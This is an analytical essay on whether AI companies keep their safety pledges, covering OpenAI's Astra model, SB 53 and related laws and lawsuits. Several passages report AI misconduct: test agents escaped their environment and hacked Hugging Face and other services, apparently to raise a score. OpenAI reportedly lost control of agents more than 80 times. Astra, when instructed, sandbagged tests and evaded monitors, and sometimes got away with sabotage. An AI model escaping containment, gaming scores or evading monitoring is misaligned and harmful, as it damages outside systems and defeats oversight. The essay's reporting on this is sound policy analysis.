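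Openly weakening a pledge is different from breaking it, and Anthropic at least explained its change in detail, but the difference may not matter much to someone who relied on the pledge. By mid-2026 Anthropic and OpenAI had each endorsed slowing or pausing AI development as an option, but neither offered to do so first. Both would support it only if companies in several countries stopped at the same time under terms that everyone could verify.

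The Future of Life Institute campaigns for tighter limits on AI, so it is not a neutral examiner. In October 2025 it organised a public statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public supports it. Two of the 37 indicators are whether a company has endorsed that statement and whether it engaged with the institute's own survey. One of the seven reviewers runs a group that campaigns for AI regulation. This probably makes the grades harsher without changing the companies' ranking much, but the individual reviewers' grades are confidential, so outsiders cannot check how much the reviewers disagreed.

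OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are among the leaders in both assessments, despite the different methods. Both methods also reward companies that publish a lot.

### What OpenAI's framework required

Neither assessment could observe what a company does when its own rule requires it to stop. OpenAI reached that point in August 2026. On 7 August it announced that it "cannot rule out" that Astra, a model it had not yet released, had Critical cyber capabilities, the higher of the two levels in its framework. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company reached this conclusion the night before, after several days of tests.

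OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) classed a model as Critical if it could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and write working attacks on them without human help, or if it could plan and carry out new kinds of attack given only a general goal. The framework required OpenAI to "halt further development" of such a model until the company had specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI also had to reduce the risk of severe harm sufficiently during development, even if it never meant to release the model.

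The duty to halt is weaker than it sounds because it lasts only until the company has written a standard, which nobody outside has to approve. OpenAI announced stricter controls in the same statement as the finding, so on a literal reading it could continue any Astra work that met them. It did so, and paused only the work that did not meet them. The duty to keep development safe seems to have had more effect. On 18 August, a significant number of Astra training and testing jobs were still on hold until OpenAI moved them to more secure systems.

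In 2025, OpenAI had also expected, though not promised, to update the framework before any of its models became Critical. On 18 August it still described a revision as future work, and on 1 September it declared that Astra had crossed the threshold. The company therefore worked out what the highest level required when it already had a model at that level and wanted to release it. The controls it chose were stricter than its old ones, which makes the timing less suspicious.

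### What stopped, and for how long

In July, a few weeks before the Astra finding, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test got out of their test environment and broke into the systems of five services, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). The agents were apparently trying to get a higher score on the test. Astra was not one of the models involved.

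OpenAI described its response in statements on 7 August, 18 August and 1 September. Several of the measures concern reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards for good results.

| When | What OpenAI did | Reason it gave |
|---|---|---|
| Immediately after the break-in | Stopped research jobs in which its most advanced models could run code or use internet tools, then restored them one by one | The break-in |
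| After the break-in, for two weeks | Paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | The break-in |
| 7 August | Paused Astra work that did not meet new security controls | Possible Critical capability |
| Until 28 August | Held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Both |
| 3 September | Released Astra | Safeguards judged sufficient |

The largest run therefore went ahead, though some smaller experimental runs were still on hold on 1 September. OpenAI released Astra less than four weeks after saying it might be Critical.

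OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) mentions "great cost and delays" to research from the security work but does not quantify them. The only cost figure it gives is for monitoring, which adds roughly 20% to the computing power that the monitored work uses. That cost continues as long as the monitoring does, so it may eventually exceed the cost of a two-week pause.

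### The rule or the break-in?

OpenAI's framework may have worked, since a model reached a threshold and the company slowed down. But an embarrassing break-in and the reaction to it may have forced the company to slow down, and it may have used the framework mainly to describe the slowdown in a respectable way.

The break-in almost certainly caused the two-week pause. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that by 30 July, a week before the Astra finding, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said the break-in forced the company to pause training. OpenAI's statement of 1 September gives the same reason. Its August statement was less clear because it listed the break-in and the Astra finding together before describing the pause, so a reader could easily have credited the framework with all of it.

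OpenAI was also under considerable pressure. In late July, executives at other AI companies demanded details of the break-in, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, avoided reporters' questions about it, according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026). Some of OpenAI's own researchers signed the "Pacing the Frontier" petition, and one of them argued that developers had to coordinate to slow down. Forlini (2026) reported in *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis* that by 7 August the affair had become a public relations crisis costing the company millions.

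The framework more plausibly explains the restrictions on Astra. Hugging Face knew that somebody had broken into its systems, so OpenAI could hardly have hidden the incident for long. But only OpenAI had the results of its tests on Astra, so the chance of exposure (p in the concealment model) was much lower. Deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold also involves judgement, and the company could have kept testing until it got a more convenient answer. Instead, it announced its doubts within a day and applied its strictest controls to a model that had nothing to do with the break-in. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the framework required the slowdown.

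This candour has less flattering explanations. A company in the middle of a scandal has reasons to look careful, and announcing that a product is extraordinarily good at hacking also advertises it. OpenAI planned to let government agencies and some safety organisations test the model, so the finding might have come out anyway. If Astra had escaped after the company privately suspected it was Critical, the damage from that silence (D) would have been enormous, especially so soon after July.

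Altman wrote that OpenAI had always said it would act if it felt that capabilities were getting ahead of safety, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). His explanation doesn't settle whether OpenAI was following a rule, but it sounds more like an executive using his judgement.

The break-in probably caused most of the stoppage, and the framework caused some additional restrictions on one model. It is hard to say whether OpenAI would have accepted those restrictions without a scandal. The company points to June 2025, when it strengthened its safeguards without one as its models approached the lower threshold for biology. But that threshold requires safeguards, not a halt to development, so it was an easier rule to follow.

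The break-in also exposed a gap in the framework. At the lower cyber threshold, its safeguards against a model acting on its own covered large-scale internal use, and its safeguards against misuse covered release, but neither covered tests. OpenAI has acknowledged that before July it did not monitor all the training and testing in which models used tools. It also believes, from later tests, that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the break-in. If so, the company already had adequate safeguards but hadn't applied them where they were needed. It now requires monitoring of all reinforcement learning and tests that involve tools, for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor.

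OpenAI made these changes without waiting for its rivals. In mid-August Anthropic said it did not need to pause its most capable models as long as it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. A few weeks later OpenAI still released what it described as its most capable model yet. This is some evidence against the argument that no developer can pause before its rivals do. But a two-week pause is only a mild test of that argument, and a company that had to stop for a year would be in a very different position.

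### The terms of the release

Two days before releasing Astra, OpenAI published *Path to Astra* (2026), which concluded that the company's safeguards reduced the risk of severe harm enough to release the model. Fried (2026) reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities* that only a limited group of testers would have its full hacking ability at first. OpenAI planned to extend access later to more people who defend computer systems.

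For everyone else, the company trained Astra to refuse harmful requests, added automated filters, and monitored the model's reasoning and actions to stop unauthorised activity. In OpenAI's tests with prompts designed to get around the rules on hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also built a test based on the July break-in, with tempting targets placed around a very hard task. GPT-5.6 Sol went after the targets in 56% of runs when OpenAI removed its usual safeguards, and Astra never did.

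These are large improvements, but the framework sets no figure for acceptable risk, so an outsider cannot tell whether 91.5% is enough. If an attacker made five attempts and each had an independent 8.5% chance of success, at least one would get past the model's refusals about 36% of the time. The attacker would still have to get past the filters and monitoring.

Monitoring may be the weaker part of this defence. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's. Astra has more control over the reasoning it writes out and is less likely to include incriminating details. When OpenAI told it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on tests without being caught and sometimes got away with sabotage.

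OpenAI considers Astra better aligned overall than GPT-5.6 Sol, partly because monitors raised about half as many serious flags for Astra in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks. That result is a little less reassuring if Astra is also better at hiding its reasons. OpenAI's evidence of evasion comes mainly from tests in which it instructed the model to evade, and Astra may not tend to do so in ordinary use. Still, the company deserves credit for publishing a finding that weakens its case for release.

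In July, the Safety Index recommended that OpenAI remove its leaders' power to override the internal group that advises them on safeguards. Within a week of the release, the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer (quoted in Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026). OpenAI had restarted its largest training run on 28 August. The restart is compatible with Pachocki's warning, because he did not call for an immediate stop, but the warning suggests that the August safeguards may not be adequate for long.

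### Promises that anyone can check

A few commitments are simple enough for outsiders to judge without access to a company's test results.

Anthropic kept its promise when it activated its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, although it had narrowed the security standard just beforehand. OpenAI acted similarly with Astra, in that both companies responded to a suspicion when they could have demanded certainty. But each company could build what it considered adequate safeguards fairly quickly and then sell the model. Neither case shows what a developer would do if the safeguards took years or proved impossible.

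OpenAI also kept its promise to report on the Hugging Face break-in. On 24 July it said it would publish a technical report after completing its review, but gave no date. On 18 August it promised the report "in the coming weeks", and published it eight days later. Two independent research firms published their own reports the same day (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). Forlini pointed out that OpenAI had still not disclosed everything.

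The July promise would have been difficult to enforce because the company decided when its review was complete. A disclosure deadline constrains a company more if it runs from an event that outsiders can date, such as the day the company tells a victim about a break-in. The deadline also has to cover incidents that no victim has noticed, but a developer can most easily keep these to itself, and outsiders cannot tell whether it has reported them on time. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, has a section on incident response and disclosure, which at least makes the subject part of the company's regular safety policy.

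The clearest failure concerns the promise companies made in Seoul in May 2024 to publish a safety framework by the next AI summit, held in Paris in February 2025. Seven of the nine companies in the Safety Index had signed. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have published frameworks. But in mid-2026, more than a year after the deadline, the Index found that Z.ai, which had signed as Zhipu AI, had none. It also urged Mistral, another signatory, to publish a full one.

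Alibaba and DeepSeek had neither signed nor published a framework. The promise may therefore have had some effect, but nine companies are far too few to show it, and the five that complied might have published frameworks anyway. Anthropic and OpenAI had already done so before the summit. Z.ai and Mistral risked little by missing the deadline because the Seoul agreement set no penalty. Mistral came last in the Index, but probably few of its customers chose a model on that basis.

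## Laws and outsiders that hold AI developers to their word

California was the first American state to set a legal penalty for breaking safety promises like those the companies made in Seoul. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) became law in September 2025 and took effect on 1 January 2026.

### How SB 53 turns a promise into a duty

The law covers companies that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Its main duties apply only to "large" developers, those that also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. A computing threshold is simple to apply, but as training methods improve, a dangerous model may fall below it.

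A large developer must publish a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk, and must review it every year. Catastrophic risk is roughly the risk that a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in one incident. When the developer releases a new or substantially changed model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessment, as the law firm O'Melveny explains. It sends assessments of models used only by its own staff to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which keeps them confidential.

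Under SB 53, a large developer's most important duty is to follow the framework it has published. The company still chooses the thresholds, tests and safeguards. If it ignores them, it faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. Only the attorney general can seek this penalty. The law can therefore penalize a company without its consent, but mostly for breaking rules the company wrote.

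This design assumes that companies have most of the technical knowledge, so the state should let them manage the risks, require them to disclose their evidence, and check what they say. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with more than a dozen contributors, calls the law a critical first step and concludes that California needs better ways to evaluate models and fuller reports of serious incidents. One contributor has since joined the Office of Emergency Services, another has joined Anthropic, and an adviser has joined OpenAI. These moves don't discredit the report, but they suggest that the state and the companies are hiring from the same small group of experts, a problem familiar to Sweden's research misconduct board.

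Legislators weakened the bill before it passed. They cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, removed contractors from its whistleblower protections, and excused false statements made reasonably and in good faith, according to another analysis for the California Legislature. The bill still had a section on independent audits in August 2025 (Stanford Law School, 2025), but the final law does not require them.

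They also limited several kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm. Under the final wording, a company that loses control of a model generally has to report the incident only if it kills or injures someone. The Hugging Face break-in injured nobody, so that rule may not have required a report, although a separate category covers some cases in which models deceive their developers.

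SB 53 also does little to stop a company from loosening its framework. A developer that makes a material change must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. This makes it harder to weaken the framework unnoticed, but nobody outside the company can block the change.

### New York and the European Union

The New York legislature first passed a version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, that would have banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor negotiated amendments that removed this ban and brought the law into line with California's SB 53. The remaining differences are that New York's law sets a shorter deadline for reporting incidents, imposes a higher penalty for repeated violations, and creates an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee developers. The American Enterprise Institute's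 *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that Illinois has also enacted a law on safety frameworks and incident reporting. It describes mandatory transparency as the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. A code of practice, published in July 2025, describes one way to comply. Signing the code is voluntary, and Meta refused, but a company that doesn't sign must still obey the act and show by other means that it does.

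| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 |
| Computing threshold | 10^26 operations | 10^26 operations | 10^25 operations |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
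| Outside evaluation | Company must disclose whether it used any | Company must disclose whether it used any | Code normally requires it, with exceptions |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Enforcer | Attorney general | Attorney general | European Commission |

All three can impose a cost without the company's consent, but the amounts differ greatly. For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, the European maximum is $600 million. The Commission can also demand information, test a model itself and order a company to withdraw it from the European market. It has had these enforcement powers only since August 2026, so it is too early to know how readily it will use them.

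### OpenAI's missing risk tiers

The clearest test of SB 53 so far concerns OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, published in May 2026. In it, OpenAI promised to assess each new model for four kinds of risk: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. The model would receive a tier from one to three for each risk, and each tier would require particular safeguards.

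OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full model in July, and Astra in September. None of the safety reports for these releases assigned a tier for any of the four risks (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 at least three times that year. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, pointed out that the law lets companies choose their own rules and only requires them to follow them.

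OpenAI replied that it was "confident" it had complied. It said its older Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach, and that the newer document explained how its practices "align with specific regulatory requirements".

OpenAI had published detailed assessments of the models under the Preparedness Framework and had put Astra in the highest category for cyber risk, so a judge might see the missing cyber tier as a technicality. But according to the Midas Project, the framework has no assessment for loss of control, a risk the July break-in had just made prominent. OpenAI did publish relevant evidence, in tests of whether Astra could evade its monitors, but without a tier, outsiders can't tell which of the promised safeguards should have applied.

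OpenAI might also argue that it assigned the tiers privately. That could satisfy a promise to assess the models, but the law separately requires a public summary of the assessment. The allegation looks fairly strong on the published text. But only the attorney general can take it to court under SB 53, and the state seems to have taken no public action over the tiers.

The maximum penalty would be $3 million if a court counted each of the three releases as one violation, or $12 million if it counted each missing tier separately. Even $12 million is less than 0.002% of the $730 billion at which investors had valued OpenAI earlier in the year. A penalty of that size adds almost nothing to D, the loss from being caught in the concealment model, although a court ruling would also harm the company's reputation.

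The Midas Project had already accused OpenAI in February over GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first that OpenAI rated High for cyber risk. The watchdog argued that this rating should have triggered safeguards against a misaligned model. OpenAI said the wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards applied only if a model could also act on its own over long periods, an ability it had no robust way to measure. It told Fortune (2026) that it had complied with the law. The later dispute makes a better case for a prosecutor because it concerns tiers that are plainly absent, rather than the meaning of a sentence.

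### Decoupling or legal drafting?

Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for the law instead of relying on its Responsible Scaling Policy. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, which sets out the Midas Project's argument, calls the framework significantly thinner than the policy because it defines risk tiers without tying them to binding safeguards. As a result, the law can hold Anthropic only to vague commitments and not to the detailed ones it made voluntarily.

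A company can have innocent reasons for keeping two documents. An internal policy has to guide engineers and change quickly, while a legal filing has to use the regulator's categories. OpenAI's four risks are the same four that the EU code singles out, which suggests that OpenAI wanted one text to satisfy several governments. Any company's lawyers would also advise against turning an ambitious goal into a legal duty, just as a hospital that aims for no infections would not promise that in a contract with its patients.

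OpenAI's case comes close to decoupling, since it published one set of categories for regulators and released its models under another. But decoupling usually hides practices that are worse than the policy, and OpenAI's working framework was in some ways stricter, because it included a duty to halt development. The company may simply have failed to follow a document its lawyers had written.

Anthropic's arrangement looks more like ordinary drafting, because nobody has shown that Anthropic ignores its compliance document. The objection is that a breach of the stronger policy may have no consequence under SB 53. The compliance document is therefore the better guide to what Anthropic must do, even though the Responsible Scaling Policy gets most of the attention.

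### Do these laws make companies promise less?

A law that punishes companies only for breaking their own promises encourages them to promise little, and especially to avoid precise promises. In August 2025, before SB 53 applied, xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, published a framework that ruled out releasing a model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released a coding model that lied 71.9% of the time, and said the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. Under SB 53, a company could lose a case over a limit that precise.

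Google's wording is harder to enforce. In its framework, Google promises new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". In February 2026 it updated a version of Gemini 3, whose score on a reasoning test rose to 84.6%, compared with 31.1% for the model Google said it was based on. According to Gallagher, Google first replied that its earlier evaluations still applied, then added that it had done further ones. An outsider would struggle to prove a breach because Google decides what counts as material.

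There is little evidence that the law itself has weakened developers' promises. Anthropic's compliance document fits the theory, but its decision to drop the promise to pause is poor evidence, because that promise was in the voluntary policy, the law's penalties are small, and the company said its reason was competition. Nobody can observe what developers would have promised without the law.

OpenAI has asked for both looser and tighter regulation. In August 2025 it asked California to treat a developer as compliant if it had signed the EU code or made a safety agreement with a federal agency (OpenAI, 2025). A year later, after the Hugging Face break-in, it asked the state to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). This shows that a developer will sometimes support tighter rules, though OpenAI was in the middle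 of a scandal and a stricter law would also bind its competitors.

Minimum standards would reduce the problem, because a company could no longer limit its legal duties by writing a document that promises less. Dean Ball, a policy analyst who has since joined OpenAI, has argued that it may be a strength that SB 53 doesn't prescribe standards, since the technology is changing too fast for legislators to know which are best. Gallagher accepts that politicians shouldn't write the technical rules but thinks the companies shouldn't either. She suggests copying financial auditing, in which an independent expert body writes the accounting standards and a federal regulator oversees that body.

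### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group in San Francisco. His office had opened a formal investigation into the Hugging Face incident in September and served a subpoena at the end of the month. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law in its title, but not SB 53, although the Unfair Competition Law lets the state base a claim on a breach of almost any other law.

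The state's main claims are that OpenAI misled the public, because it promised close monitoring and secure test environments but "failed to comply with its own internal policies", and that its tests were a public nuisance, because they endangered anyone with a computer connected to the internet. According to the complaint, OpenAI removed safeguards from models during testing, missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it.

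California also alleges in its complaint that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI had publicly disclosed 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Some of the others may have been trivial, and SB 53 probably did not require the company to report most of them. But if the figures are right, the public knew of about a third of the cases, and the state learned of the rest only because it could investigate. Even then, the state says, OpenAI answered its subpoenas mostly with blog posts, other public material and redacted messages.

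OpenAI disputes this account. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) quotes a spokesperson who said the suit singled out one company for a problem every major lab had identified. He said OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and cooperated with the attorney general. As of early December, the suit was less than three weeks old and no court had tested either side's claims.

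This is the most serious attempt so far to hold a developer liable for failing to live up to its safety claims. The state wants a court to order changes in how OpenAI works and to take any profits from the alleged violations. It also wants penalties of up to $2,500 per violation from each defendant. The total depends on what the court counts as a violation. Eighty incidents would cost the two defendants up to $400,000 in total, while 100,000 misled customers would cost them up to $500 million. California courts have accepted high counts before, upholding about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson, under this law and a related one on false advertising, for misleading marketing of pelvic implants.

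The Unfair Competition Law can apply to voluntary promises that SB 53 doesn't cover, because a company can deceive people with any public statement. A developer therefore can't escape all liability by moving its strong promises to a voluntary policy. It might respond by describing its safeguards more vaguely or saying less about them.

Private groups can use the same law, but with more difficulty. Four days before the state sued, four nonprofits, including Public Citizen, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and two SpaceX companies (Irreplaceable Education Fund, *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, 2026). Much of the complaint's introduction quotes the companies' own warnings about catastrophe. The nonprofits are asking for a court order and cannot collect civil penalties. Private plaintiffs must also show that the conduct cost them money or property,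 which may be hard when most of the harm they fear has not happened.

### Staff who speak out

Employees are often the only people who know that a company has broken its own rule. In May 2024, Vox reported that departing OpenAI staff had to sign an agreement never to criticise the company, or risk losing shares they had already earned. Many of them had most of their wealth in those shares. Sam Altman apologised and said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares. Although no regulator had acted, the publicity forced the company to drop the terms and release most former employees from them.

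SB 53 now bans any contract or policy that prevents a "covered employee" from reporting a serious danger to the attorney general or a federal authority, and bans retaliation against those who do. The law firm Steptoe notes that employees can sue the company themselves, so enforcement of this protection does not depend on the attorney general. The protection can penalize a company without its consent, and it makes a breach more likely to be discovered.

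But the protection covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, which leaves out contractors and most other staff. It applies to reports made to the authorities and to certain people inside the company, but not to reports made to journalists or outside researchers.

In October 2026, OpenAI was in a dispute with Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, three safety researchers it had fired for what it called a "breach of trust". The company said they had violated clear policies on sensitive information and that the decision had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) reports that Korbak was told the reason was how he had communicated with METR, the evaluator OpenAI had brought in to investigate the break-in. Korbak said that talking to METR was his job.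 Balesni believed the company had fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

OpenAI has published few details, so outsiders cannot judge who is right. A company needs to protect secrets, including ones that would help an attacker. Yet even if the researchers' account is correct, SB 53 might not help them, because METR is not a public authority. The three also said that the way OpenAI talked about the firings discouraged others from speaking freely. If so, employees could remain reluctant to report concerns, whether or not the dismissals were justified.

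### Auditors and evaluators

An outside evaluator can find problems that a company's own staff have missed or played down, but it usually needs the company's invitation. METR could examine the Hugging Face incident and Anthropic's Risk Report because both companies gave it access. An evaluator can embarrass a developer by publishing what it finds, but it cannot demand documents or fine anyone, and a developer that dislikes its conclusions can choose not to invite it back. The researchers whom OpenAI fired urged the company to keep a promise to let third-party safety monitors work inside it, but whether that happens also depends on OpenAI.

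California has twice considered making audits compulsory. SB 1047 would have required them, starting in 2028 in the version described by a California Assembly analysis, but the governor vetoed the bill in 2024. The August 2025 draft of SB 53 also had an audit section, but it was later removed. The EU code comes closest to a requirement. Its signatories must use qualified independent evaluators unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they cannot find a suitable evaluator after a proper search. The second exception could be important while qualified evaluators are scarce.

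Compulsory audits might still achieve little. Gallagher expects that Anthropic would pass an audit against its compliance framework, because she thinks the company designed the framework to be easy to meet. Evidence from the chemical industry supports her concern, since certification under Responsible Care had no detectable effect on emissions or accidents. An audit is more useful if the auditor can also report dangers that the framework omits, and if the company cannot choose or dismiss the auditor.

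### Federal testing before release

The federal government began testing AI models before release under voluntary agreements. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic each agreed to give the US AI Safety Institute, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, access to major new models before and after release. The agreements let government scientists find problems early but gave them no power to stop a release. An executive order of June 2026 kept the voluntary approach, calling for a framework under which the government could examine top models up to 30 days before release. The order stated that it did not create a licensing requirement.

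The government has not always waited for consent. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. An analysis in Lawfare that October called the result a licensing system in practice. Withdrawing a flagship product for almost three weeks probably costs a developer far more than SB 53's maximum penalty for a single violation. But the government can use export controls whether or not a company has broken its own safety policy, so they serve more to control developers than to hold them to their promises.

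The Federal Trade Commission, which can sue companies for deceptive claims, may be better placed to hold AI developers to their word. Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* said in October that the agency was reportedly close to escalating an inquiry into OpenAI and other developers. At the same time, companies were starting to adopt a self-regulatory safety framework that President Trump had laid out.

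Congress could also override state AI laws. The White House recommended this in March 2026 without proposing any federal requirement for safety frameworks or independent checks, according to Gallagher. If Congress overrode the laws without adding such a requirement, developers could again break their own frameworks without penalty under SB 53 or the RAISE Act.
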